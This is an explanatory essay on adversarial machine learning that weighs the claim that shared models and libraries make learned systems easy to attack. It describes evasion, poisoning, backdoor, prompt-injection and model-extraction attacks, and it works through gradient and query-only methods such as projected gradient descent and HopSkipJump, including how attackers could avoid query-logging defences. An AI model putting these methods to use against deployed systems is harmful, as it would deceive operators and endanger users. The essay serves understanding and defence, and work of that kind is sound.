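# Why machine-learning systems are comparatively easy to attack, and how far that holds

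## The claim and the terms it uses

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples. NCCoE, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes machine learning as computers learning "without being programmed". Spam filters, face recognition, chatbots and the vision systems of self-driving cars all depend on machine learning, and people have deliberately made each of them fail.

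One claim is that machine-learning systems are easier to attack than earlier software because developers build them from the same kinds of model, train them in the same ways on the same data, and run them on the same libraries (collections of ready-made code that many programs use). This claim combines several statements, some about how models learn and others about how much developers share, and any one of them could be false even if the rest are true.

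### How a trained model comes by its behaviour

A trained model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and outputs numbers, such as a probability for each possible label. The output is useless when the weights are random, and training is the search for better weights.

The search needs training data and a loss. The loss is a formula that gives a high number when the model's output is far from the right answer and a low number when it is near. For a model f with weights w, and n training examples that each pair an input x with its right answer y, the quantity to bring down is the average

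L(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the loss on a single example. The training program computes the gradient of L, which is the list of slopes that says how the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. It then moves every weight a little way downhill, w ← w − η·∇L(w), where η is a small step size, and repeats this a great many times. For a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, the input is a stretch of text and the right answer is the fragment of text that comes next, so almost any page on the web can serve as training data.

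Hand-written software follows rules that programmers wrote. In a spam filter, for example, a rule might block any message that contains the word "lottery" and comes from an unknown sender. A learned filter might instead hold thousands of weights, such as +2.1 for "lottery" and −1.4 for "agenda", and block a message when the sum passes some threshold. These weights come from training, and nobody chose them individually. If the written rule lets a bad message through, the programmer can find the line responsible and change it, but a learned filter's mistake comes from weights that also help to sort every other message.

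The contrast is less clear in a working product, because deploying a learned model also means deploying a good deal of hand-written code that loads the model's file, feeds it inputs and acts on its outputs.

### Where an attacker can get in

The attack surface of a system is all the points where an attacker can supply something that the system will process. NIST issued its first draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2019 (NIST, 2019), followed it with guidelines in January 2024, and finalised a revised edition in 2025. The newest version is a draft of 9 November 2026 (SP 2400-102 E2026), open for comment until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) sorts attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agentic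 systems, meaning models that take actions through other software, and the draft has a separate index of attacks on them. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to use the new term for the same technologies.

The dimensions of the scheme and the classes of attack that follow come from the previous edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

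Once a model is in use, an attacker can alter an input to make the model get it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is usually one that a person would overlook. Vassilev and colleagues list several cases, including stop signs that a classifier labeled as speed-limit signs and people whom a recognition system misidentified because of their glasses.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker places data in a training set to change what the model learns. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from its conversations, and in less than 24 hours users had corrupted it so badly that Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to teach its spam filter to let their later ones through. Both systems kept learning from the public after release. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning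 hard to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training, but they call it potentially practical against language models trained on text from all over the web. A backdoor is a special case in which the model learns a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. It requires more of the attacker, who has to influence both the training data and the later input.

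A third way to attack a system is through its supply chain: the training code, the libraries, or the file in which a supplier delivers a model. Many developers start from a pretrained model, which someone else trained on a large dataset for reuse in many products, and their systems inherit whatever its maker left in it.

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection. An attacker places text in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email that a user has asked an assistant to summarise, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and distinguish it from attacks in which the user is the attacker and types the text in directly.

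An attacker may use any of these methods to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong outputs, or get private information out of it. With generative models, the attacker may also seek misuse, which means getting the model to do something its owner has blocked. Vassilev and colleagues leave out conventional attacks on the computers and platforms that run a model, which they assign to the ordinary taxonomies of computer security. So the claim about ease of attack covers more than adversarial machine learning, because it includes shared libraries, which can have the same coding errors as any other program.

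How much the attacker knows matters as much as the point of entry. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. (Vassilev and colleagues use a stricter definition that also requires knowledge of the training data and settings.) In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs, like any customer of an online service. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical kind; researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system performs in the worst case. Grey-box attacks lie in between. For example, the attacker may know the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) but not its weights.

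An attacker can sometimes move along this scale. In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to build a copy of the model. Research that Vassilev and colleagues review found that an exact copy is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent one is computationally prohibitive in general, yet researchers have extracted models from several online services. An attacker who recovers weights this way can use them in white-box methods. If the developer built on a public model, most of the weights may already be public before the attacker sends any queries.

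### The premises

Taken apart, the claim comes to eight premises.

1. One general procedure finds inputs on which a model fails. The attacker does not have to study each model as a special case, because gradients can guide a search over inputs much as they guide training over weights.
2. Those failing inputs lie close to ordinary ones. Researchers usually fix closeness with a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change an attacker may make to an input: for example 8/255 of the brightness range for each pixel. Without some such limit the first premise would be trivial, since anyone can change a picture of a stop sign by painting over it.
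3. Attacks transfer. An attack prepared on a surrogate model, which the attacker controls and uses in place of the target, also succeeds against the target.
4. Models inherit flaws from shared weights and shared data. Developers take a pretrained model as the backbone, the main network of their system, and adapt it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Flaws in the original can survive this.
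5. Machine-learning systems run on the same few libraries, so a coding error in one of them exposes many products.
6. Language models receive instructions and data in a single stream, with no reliable mark to tell one from the other.
7. Flaws are hard to remove once someone has found them.
8. Earlier software lacked these properties, or had them to a lesser degree.

The last premise, which turns a list of weaknesses into a comparison, is the one that writers on the subject most easily take for granted. NIST's wording gives it less support than one might expect. The 2019 draft describes the data-driven approach as introducing "additional security challenges", and Vassilev and colleagues write of new routes for attack beyond the threats that traditional software faces. Both statements are about the size of the attack surface, and a new route for attack isn't necessarily easier to exploit than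 an old one. At least one of the properties also has a precedent in hand-written software. Vassilev and colleagues compare the mixing of instructions and data with the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

The premise about removal also needs care. Vassilev and colleagues note that some cryptographic algorithms can be proved secure under stated conditions, but that no comparable proofs exist for the learning algorithms in common use, so most defences are trusted because they have worked so far. NIST (2026) goes further and puts forward a mathematical proof, extending the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, to support a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. But cryptography is an unusually demanding standard. Most hand-written software has no security proof either, and its owners also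 rely on monitoring and updating.

### Two contrasts in one claim

The claim conflates the difference between learned and hand-written systems with the difference between shared and bespoke ones. Software is shared if many users run the same code and bespoke if someone wrote it for a single user, and the same distinction applies to models. Together, the two differences give four kinds of system.

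| | Shared | Bespoke |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned** | An image classifier built on a public backbone | A private model trained from scratch on private data |
| **Hand-written** | OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypts internet traffic for a great many programs | One firm's in-house program |

People who find the claim obvious are often comparing a classifier whose backbone anyone can download (top left of the table) with a program that no outsider has seen (bottom right). These systems differ in both learning and sharing, so even if the classifier is easier to attack, we can't tell which difference is responsible. We can isolate the effect of learning by comparing systems in the same column, either the classifier with OpenSSL or the private model with the in-house program, and the effect of sharing by comparing systems in the same row.

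The premises divide along the same lines, though not perfectly. The general search procedure, the closeness of failing inputs and the mixing of instructions with data would all apply even to a model that its owner had never shared. Inherited flaws and common libraries come from sharing, and can affect a hand-written product too. Transfer could belong to either group. If it depends on common weights, it comes from sharing. But if two models trained separately on similar data fail on the same inputs, learning itself has made them alike, and keeping a model private protects it less than its owner might hope.

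"Bespoke" is also a matter of degree. A private model trained on private data normally still runs on a public library, just as an in-house program runs on an operating system written by others.

### What "easy" can mean

NIST's dimensions describe an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but they do not measure how easy an attack is. People use at least six measures of ease, and they often switch between them when arguing about the claim.

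In practice, an attacker first needs access. Sending queries to a public service requires an account, and planting text on a web page that an assistant may read requires little more. But changing the training data, the weights or the source code usually requires a break-in, a dishonest supplier or a developer who collects data carelessly.

The skill an attack requires is a separate matter, and it tends to fall over time as methods from research papers become free software that people can run without understanding it. Vassilev and colleagues mention two public libraries with ready-made membership-inference attacks, which determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data.

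Money and queries are linked because many services charge per query. Both also affect how to interpret an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack causes the failure it aims at. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, that chance is about 95% after 300 attempts. A defence that stops 99 attempts in 100 is therefore weak against an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts for a few dollars, but much stronger if the operator closes the attacker's account after the third failure.

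An attack that took months to prepare may still take little effort per victim if the attacker can reuse it against thousands of targets. The condition that allows this is called monoculture, a population of systems so alike that one flaw affects many of them.

An attacker can continue until the flaw is repaired. Hand-written software is usually repaired with a patch, which helps only those who install it. A model may instead be retrained or have a filter placed around it. In a report on a workshop about AI incidents, quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST warns that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Shared components also help the defender here, since one correction can reach all their users.

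The last measure is damage, which depends mostly on what the surrounding system lets the model do. The same injected sentence might spoil a summary in one product and, in another, make an assistant with access to the user's email send out private files.

These measures often give different answers. An attacker who has a model's weights can produce an adversarial photograph with free software, but may achieve nothing worse than a wrong caption. Getting the same result without the weights, against a service that limits queries, can take serious work. An expert may need months to find and exploit a memory error in a widely used library, but the exploit can then give full control of every machine that has not yet installed the patch. The photograph takes less skill, but the library flaw gives the attacker far more reuse and damage for the effort.

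## One search procedure works on almost any trained model

Making an adversarial photograph takes little skill. The hard part is working out which pixels to change and in which direction, and every training program already does that calculation for another purpose.

### Slopes for the input

Training by gradient requires a chain of arithmetic operations from the input to the loss, each of which has a slope. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes together, starting from the loss and working backwards, to find the effect of each weight on the loss. Modern libraries do this automatically for whatever chain of operations a developer writes. Because the input is part of the same chain, an attacker who has the weights can hold them fixed and continue back to the pixels to get the slope of the loss for every pixel at once, written ∇ₓL. This takes roughly as much computation as one training step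 on one image.

In the learned spam filter described earlier, the slope for each word is that word's weight, so an attacker who sees that "agenda" has a weight of −1.4 adds it to the message.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned these slopes into an attack with a single step:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The sign function replaces each slope with +1 or −1, so every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the full budget ε, whichever raises the loss. Training also follows the slope of the loss, but it adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

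Goodfellow and colleagues tried the step on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They set ε to a quarter of the brightness range, which allows a large change, although people can still read the digits. A simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, and a neural network misclassified 89.4%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, another network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixel values. For logistic regression, a model that only adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability, the single step is exactly the most damaging change that ε permits. When the model had to tell 3s from 7s, the step raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

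In a neural network the slopes change as the image changes, so one large step soon relies on out-of-date information. Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and recomputes the slopes after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)) )

Here α is the step size and Π, the projection, brings any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale and the budget is 8. If a step takes it to 109, the projection returns it to 108. (The name says "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

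A search that follows slopes can get stuck on a minor peak, so its success could depend on where it starts. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by starting the search from 100,000 random points within the budget around a single image, then doing the same for several other images. For each image, the searches ended at points far apart but with nearly the same loss. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better, though they accept that isolated higher peaks may exist. Their evidence comes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny by current standards.

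Neither formula includes layers, neurons or anything else specific to the model's design. Developers can train a new architecture by gradient only if its chain of operations has slopes, and an attacker can use those slopes too. A developer could still add a component without slopes after training. This is one of several defences that hide gradients, which have had mixed results.

The procedure also works on vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* applies projected gradient descent to PaliGemma 2, an openly available model. One part of PaliGemma 2 converts the image into tokens, the units a language model reads, and a language model then processes them with the question's tokens. The test image showed a red traffic light, the question was whether to stop or go, and the attacker could change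 only the image. The loss was the gap between the model's scores for "stop" and "go" as the next word. After four steps "stop" still led, by 13.1 to 11.8. After eight steps "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after twenty by 13.7 to 5.6.

With "eject" as the target, the same loop made the model answer "eject". A classifier with two labels could not have given that answer, and an application's designers might not have planned for it. The demonstration used one photograph and full access to the model, so it doesn't give a success rate. NVIDIA also confined the changes to a small patch, as an attacker with a sticker would have to. It found the patch so sensitive to exact placement that it would be unlikely to work on a real traffic light. Varying the position and lighting during the search can produce patches that are less sensitive to those changes.

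### Attacking without the weights

A customer of an online service has no weights and so can't run backpropagation. If the service returns probabilities, the customer can still measure slopes by experiment. The formula, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives in its account of such attacks, is

∂F/∂xᵢ ≈ ( F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

where F is the probability that the service reports, h is a small number, and eᵢ means "change input value i and nothing else". In words: make one pixel value slightly higher, then slightly lower, and compare the answers. This takes two queries per value. A 224×224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so one gradient costs 301,056 queries, and twenty steps of projected gradient descent would cost about six million.

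*ZOO* (2017) made the approach workable by estimating slopes for only some of the values at a time, searching over a coarser version of the image, and concentrating on the pixels that matter most. The attack worked on Inception-v3, a large network for classifying photographs, and was nearly as successful as a leading white-box attack. It still used many queries, and the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) says the estimation takes a lot of computation.

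An attacker can reduce the number of queries much further by not measuring slopes at all. The Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, uses random search. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) describes how the attack picks a random square of the image, shifts its pixels by an amount within the budget, and checks the margin between the score of the correct label and that of its closest rival. The attacker keeps only the changes that narrow the margin. Each query tests a full-sized change to many pixels, whereas finite differences needs two queries to estimate the slope for one pixel. The paper uses the Square Attack against Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, a recent alternative to the standard neural network. The attack needs no adjustment for them because it uses only inputs and scores.

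Many deployed systems do not reveal scores. Malware detectors, for instance, often compare the score with a threshold and report only "malicious" or "benign", as *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out. This seems to leave an attacker unable to tell whether a small change helped, since almost every such change produces the same answer.

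Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, got around this by working at the boundary where the answer changes. Their attack begins with an image that the model already gets wrong, such as the original with a lot of random noise mixed in. A binary search between this image and the original finds a point on the boundary. There, the attack tries a batch of tiny random pushes u₁ … u_B and estimates the best direction as

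(1/B) · Σ φ(x + δ·u_b) · u_b

where δ is the size of the push and φ is +1 if the model's answer is wrong and −1 if it is right. Pushes that lead to a wrong answer count in favour of their direction and the others count against, so that over the batch most of the randomness cancels out. The attack steps that way, then uses another binary search to move back towards the original, and repeats. The first batch has 100 pushes. This gives only a rough direction, but a rough direction for 150,528 values at once is a bargain compared with 301,056 queries for an accurate one.

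When Chen and colleagues wrote, Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. The table below gives their results and the time each attack would take at that rate. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They rescaled the photographs to 224×224 pixels.

| Attack | What it achieves | Queries | Time at 1,800 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences, 224×224 colour image | One gradient | 301,056 | 2 h 47 min |
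| HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10, any wrong label | Every pixel within 8/255 of the original, for about 70% of images | 1,000 | 33 s |
| HopSkipJump, ImageNet, any wrong label | Every pixel within 16/255, for half of images | 1,000 | 33 s |
| HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10, a chosen label | Changes about as small as those of white-box attacks | 5,000–10,000 | 3–6 min |
| HopSkipJump, ImageNet, any wrong label | Changes about as small as those of white-box attacks | 10,000–15,000 | 6–8 min |

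The last row makes the black-box attack look slightly better than it was, because the white-box attacks in that comparison had to produce a particular label, which is harder. When HopSkipJump had to do the same on ImageNet, it could not match them within 25,000 queries. The ImageNet figures also come from only 100 images. Even so, the number of queries needed was falling fast. Boundary Attack, an earlier decision-only method, needed 20,000 queries to reach the CIFAR-10 result that HopSkipJump reached with 1,000. The target's design made little difference, as two networks with quite different structures, trained on the same data, were fooled at about the same rate.

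### Ready-made attacks

Chen and colleagues released their code and made the attack available in CleverHans and Foolbox, two popular Python packages for producing adversarial examples. The user supplies a model and an image, picks an attack by name, and sets the limits of the search, and the package does the calculus. Chen and colleagues also designed HopSkipJump to need no tuning, which removes one of the few remaining tasks that require experience.

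Packages spread because researchers need them. To show that their attack, HopSkipJump, was better, Chen and colleagues had to run three older attacks, using the inventors' published code and settings. They took the noisy starting image from Foolbox's default procedure. They also recommend HopSkipJump to people who build defences, as a first test that takes little computation. Defenders can use every new attack of this kind to check their work, and attackers can use it as a finished tool.

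It is harder to establish how much skill this saves. Running a known attack on a downloaded model now takes a few lines of code, but the packages don't give an attacker access to anyone's system or solve practical problems, such as a sticker that works only in one exact position. They save the most skill for an attacker who controls every pixel of the input and either has the weights or can query the model freely.

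### Support vector machines and decision trees

This kind of search defeated other models before it defeated neural networks. Researchers had studied evasion of simpler, mostly linear classifiers, such as spam filters, since at least 2004. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues extended the idea to any classifier with a differentiable score. Like projected gradient descent, their algorithm steps along the gradient, limits the total change, and projects back whenever a step exceeds that limit.

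Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, which counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file's internal structure. Removing content tends to break a PDF, so they allowed the attacker only to add keywords. One target was a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap between them. It was a common choice before deep networks became dominant. With five to ten added keywords, malicious files almost always got past it. The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until that keyword's count reached the permitted maximum, then moved to the next.

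The neural networks that Biggio and colleagues tested held out much better against the plain version of the attack. Their scores were almost flat for most malicious files, so the search had almost no slope to follow and stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues kept the search going by adding a second term, which rewarded resemblance to known legitimate files, to the quantity being minimised. A model's gradient can therefore be almost useless to an attacker until the attacker chooses a different quantity to minimise.

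Decision trees are a harder test because they have no useful gradient. A tree is a series of yes-or-no checks, such as whether a certain pixel is darker than some threshold, and each path ends in a number. An ensemble adds the numbers from many trees. Changing a pixel slightly has no effect until the pixel crosses a threshold, and then the total jumps.

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) presents two attacks on tree ensembles. An ensemble's output jumps only when a pixel's value crosses a threshold, so an attacker has a finite list of possibilities to consider for each pixel. The first attack writes the entire ensemble as a set of linear constraints with yes-or-no variables and uses a general-purpose solver to find the smallest change that flips the label. The second is a greedy search that repeatedly changes the single pixel that helps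 most until the label flips.

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models on telling handwritten 2s from 6s, including a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees, a random forest of 80 trees and a neural network. The two tree ensembles were among the most accurate, with error rates of 0.25% and 0.20%, but they were also the easiest to fool by all four measures of distance in the study. A support vector machine with a curved boundary appeared to be the hardest to fool.

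The tree problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that solves every instance. In practice, the solver worked on ordinary ensembles. The only exception was the boosted trees that Kantchelian and colleagues had retrained on more than 11 million altered images, on which it was still running after a day. Fooling the retrained model required changing more pixels than before, but smaller changes were enough by the other three measures.

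*Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) lists deep networks, support vector machines, logistic regression, decision trees and nearest-neighbour models among those that researchers had fooled. The first premise of the claim therefore holds across a wide range of models, though in a looser form than "gradients find the failures". These attacks all treat evasion as an optimisation problem, in which they minimise some quantity while limiting the change to the input, and they use whichever general method suits the model. Where gradients exist, using them takes the least computation.

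### Text

A pixel can change by as little as 1/255, but a word can't change by a small amount. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the loss has a slope for each number. But following those slopes soon leads to points between tokens, which don't correspond to any text.

Biggio and colleagues describe the same difficulty for discrete inputs. An attacker could test every valid neighbour of the current input, but this takes a great many queries. In a passage of 20 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about a million ways to replace a single token. They propose instead choosing the valid neighbour that lies closest to the direction given by the gradient. One gradient can rank all million replacements, but the ranking is unreliable because a gradient describes tiny changes and replacing a token is a big one. The attacker has to run the model on many of the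 highest-ranked candidates to find out which ones help, then compute a new ranking after each replacement.

Keyword counts in a PDF are also discrete, yet ten additions or fewer were enough to evade the linear detector. The search was easy because the slope of a linear model predicts the effect of a large change as accurately as that of a small one. The search takes much more computation when discrete inputs are combined with a highly non-linear model, as they are in language models.

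The altered input must also still serve its purpose. A spam message must still sell something, and malware must still run. Biggio and colleagues add that some systems convert documents into numbers in ways that are hard to reverse, so an attacker may work out the ideal numbers but be unable to write a document that produces them. The search is slower and less certain on text than on images, but this doesn't make language models safe, because an attacker can skip the search and write instructions in plain words, as in prompt injection.

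### Services that limit or log queries

The query counts above apply to a service that answers every request. A limit of 1,800 requests a minute makes finite differences impractical but barely delays HopSkipJump. At 100 requests a day, 1,000 queries would take ten days per image, which would deter most attackers who want to alter many images.

Logging queries may be the better defence. Chen and colleagues note that an operator can treat a burst of similar queries as a sign of fraud, and give this as a reason to prefer attacks that use few queries. But most of a HopSkipJump batch consists of copies of one picture with slightly different noise, and even on CIFAR-10 a convincing result took around 500 queries. An operator who compares each new image with recent ones from the same account has a good chance of noticing the attack well before then. The attacker can open more accounts and slow down,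 though this takes money and time, and the operator has to put up with false alarms from honest customers who send near-identical frames of video.

Such a log doesn't protect a model that runs on the customer's own machine, such as an offline malware detector. The attacker can query that model as often as the hardware allows. Against a closely watched service, the attacker's best option may be to do all the searching on a surrogate model and send the service only the finished image.

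## Why very small input changes are enough

Projected gradient descent succeeds within 8/255 of a photograph because the model already misclassifies some image that close. This is odd for a model that classifies nearly all ordinary photographs correctly. Researchers have proposed several explanations since 2014, but they still have no consensus on the mechanism, according to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025).

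### Many small effects add up

Suppose a model scores a 224×224 colour image by multiplying each of its 150,528 values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight and adding up the results. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each value by up to ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing one value moves the score by only 0.0003. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the same way:

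ε · m · d = (8/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 47

where m is the average size of a weight and d is the number of inputs. If the attacker chose the direction of each change by coin toss, most of them would cancel out, and the score would typically move by ε · m · √d ≈ 0.12. The aligned change is √d ≈ 388 times as effective, although it alters each pixel by exactly the same amount.

Whether a change of 47 is large depends on how much the score normally varies between photographs. If the signs of the weights are random and each value varies from photograph to photograph with a standard deviation of 0.25, the score varies by about 1. Scores from trained weights vary more, because those weights follow real patterns in the images, but they can vary by much more than 1 and still by far less than 47.

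Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this explanation along with their one-step attack. They argued that it also applies to neural networks, whose designers choose nearly linear components because these are easier to train. When they moved an MNIST digit steadily in the attack direction, the network's scores changed in nearly straight lines, and it gave wrong answers over a long continuous stretch. Networks trained on digits with random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits, about as many as an ordinary network, whereas training on attacked digits brought the figure down to 17.9%. The arithmetic above predicts that training on random noise would help little, since such noise almost never points in the harmful direction.

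Near-linearity can't fully explain this, though. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that some adversarial examples lie where the model is not locally linear, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. An older alternative, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes to Tanay and Griffin, is that the boundary between classes tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, until it passes close to the data.

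The sum also grows with d only if the weights keep their size as inputs are added. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of increasing d alone. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, which adds no new information. A classifier could average each block, and they prove that the best possible classifier is exactly as robust on the large digits as on the small ones, relative to the size of the image. Yet ordinary training produced networks that were far easier to fool on the large digits. So extra inputs do make ordinary models weaker, but this is because training misses an easy remedy.

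### Geometry in high dimensions

Other explanations are based on the geometry of high-dimensional space, with little reference to the model. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task in which each input consists of 500 numbers. These are the coordinates of a point on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the model has to classify which sphere the point is on.

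"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network trained on 50 million points to tell two concentric spheres apart. It made no errors on 20 million test points, but projected gradient descent still found errors, even when the search was confined to the sphere, where every point is a legitimate input. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error found was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the training was repeated with fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

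The reason is that nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator (any equator, since the sphere looks the same from every side). Suppose a model errs on a share μ of the inner sphere. The errors are most out of the way if they all sit together in a cap around one pole, but even a small share of the surface needs a cap that reaches almost to the equator, which puts it close to almost everything else. Gilmer and colleagues show that the average distance to an error can be at most about

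Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. At one error in ten million it is about 0.23. A model that makes 100,000 times fewer errors therefore gains little more than a doubling of the distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and all of them came close to this limit wherever their error rates were high enough to measure.

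Errors on the spheres can still be avoided. A small network with quadratic units, which suit the task, learned a perfect solution from unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that classifies almost all inputs correctly, attacked or not, after training on a modest number of examples. The theorem also applies only to the spheres. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of digits, yet the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 6.59. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, that distance was only 1.3, about a fifth of what was geometrically possible.

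Shafahi and colleagues proved a more general limit, which holds for every classifier of images with values between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible images, and pick a random member of it. The chance that the classifier either gets it wrong already or can be fooled by a change of Euclidean length ε is at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U measures how concentrated the class is. It is the class's highest density relative to that of images spread evenly over the whole space. When U is small, adversarial examples are unavoidable.

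The guarantee depends on that assumption. Changing all 150,528 values by 8/255 gives a length of about 12.2, and at that length the formula gives a meaningful bound only if U is below about 10⁴⁰⁶. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, which raises U. If the neighbours narrow each value down to a tenth of its range, U is around 10¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ and the formula guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues accept that nobody knows the exact distribution of real images, and they call the question in their title ill-posed. Their experiments suggest that how much the images vary matters more than how many values each contains. Both CIFAR-10 and MNIST have ten classes, but networks were far easier to fool on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values each, than on MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 values, which vary less.

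Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if a robust classifier exists for a task, the data must be concentrated: nearly all the examples of at least one class fit into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. People recognise slightly altered pictures very well, so natural images are probably concentrated in this way, and the impossibility results need not apply to them. Concentration alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes might be concentrated in the same region. But a robust classifier does exist if each class has its own small region and, for nearly all the data, these regions are more than 2ε apart. It gives each class's label to every point within ε of that class's region.

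The proof doesn't provide a way to find those regions for photographs, so developers still have the same practical problem. But it indicates that the task is solvable rather than impossible, and that ordinary training fails to solve it.

Design and dimension can still make a network vulnerable before training begins. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for several kinds of convolutional network (a standard design for images) when their weights are random. These networks haven't learned from any data, so the data can't be the cause. The proof doesn't establish whether the same holds for trained weights.

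### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas and colleagues argue instead that the model is right to respond to the small changes, at least by the standard its developers trained it on. They define a feature as any number that can be calculated from an image. A feature is useful if it tends to go with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker makes the worst change within the budget. Training rewards the model for using useful features, whether or not they are robust.

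If photographs of cats and dogs differed in a faint texture by 2/255 of the brightness range, and the texture hardly varied within each class, it would identify the animal almost perfectly, and training would give it a large weight. An attacker who could change each pixel by up to 8/255 could then replace the cat texture with the dog texture without a person noticing.

To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For each CIFAR-10 image, they chose a new class at random and used projected gradient descent to alter the image until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. The alterations had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, or about 2/255 for each value if spread evenly. The researchers then gave each altered image its new label, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a fresh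 network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images.

A network that learned only from what people see would do no better than chance, which is 10%. The table shows the results. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "bird".

| Training set | CIFAR-10, normal test images | Restricted ImageNet, normal test images |
|---|---|---|
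| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class relabelled as the next on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. In that version every dog got the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible animal would have learned to mislabel every dog. The trained network still scored more than four times chance on CIFAR-10, so the tiny alterations must have carried information about what the new class really looks like.

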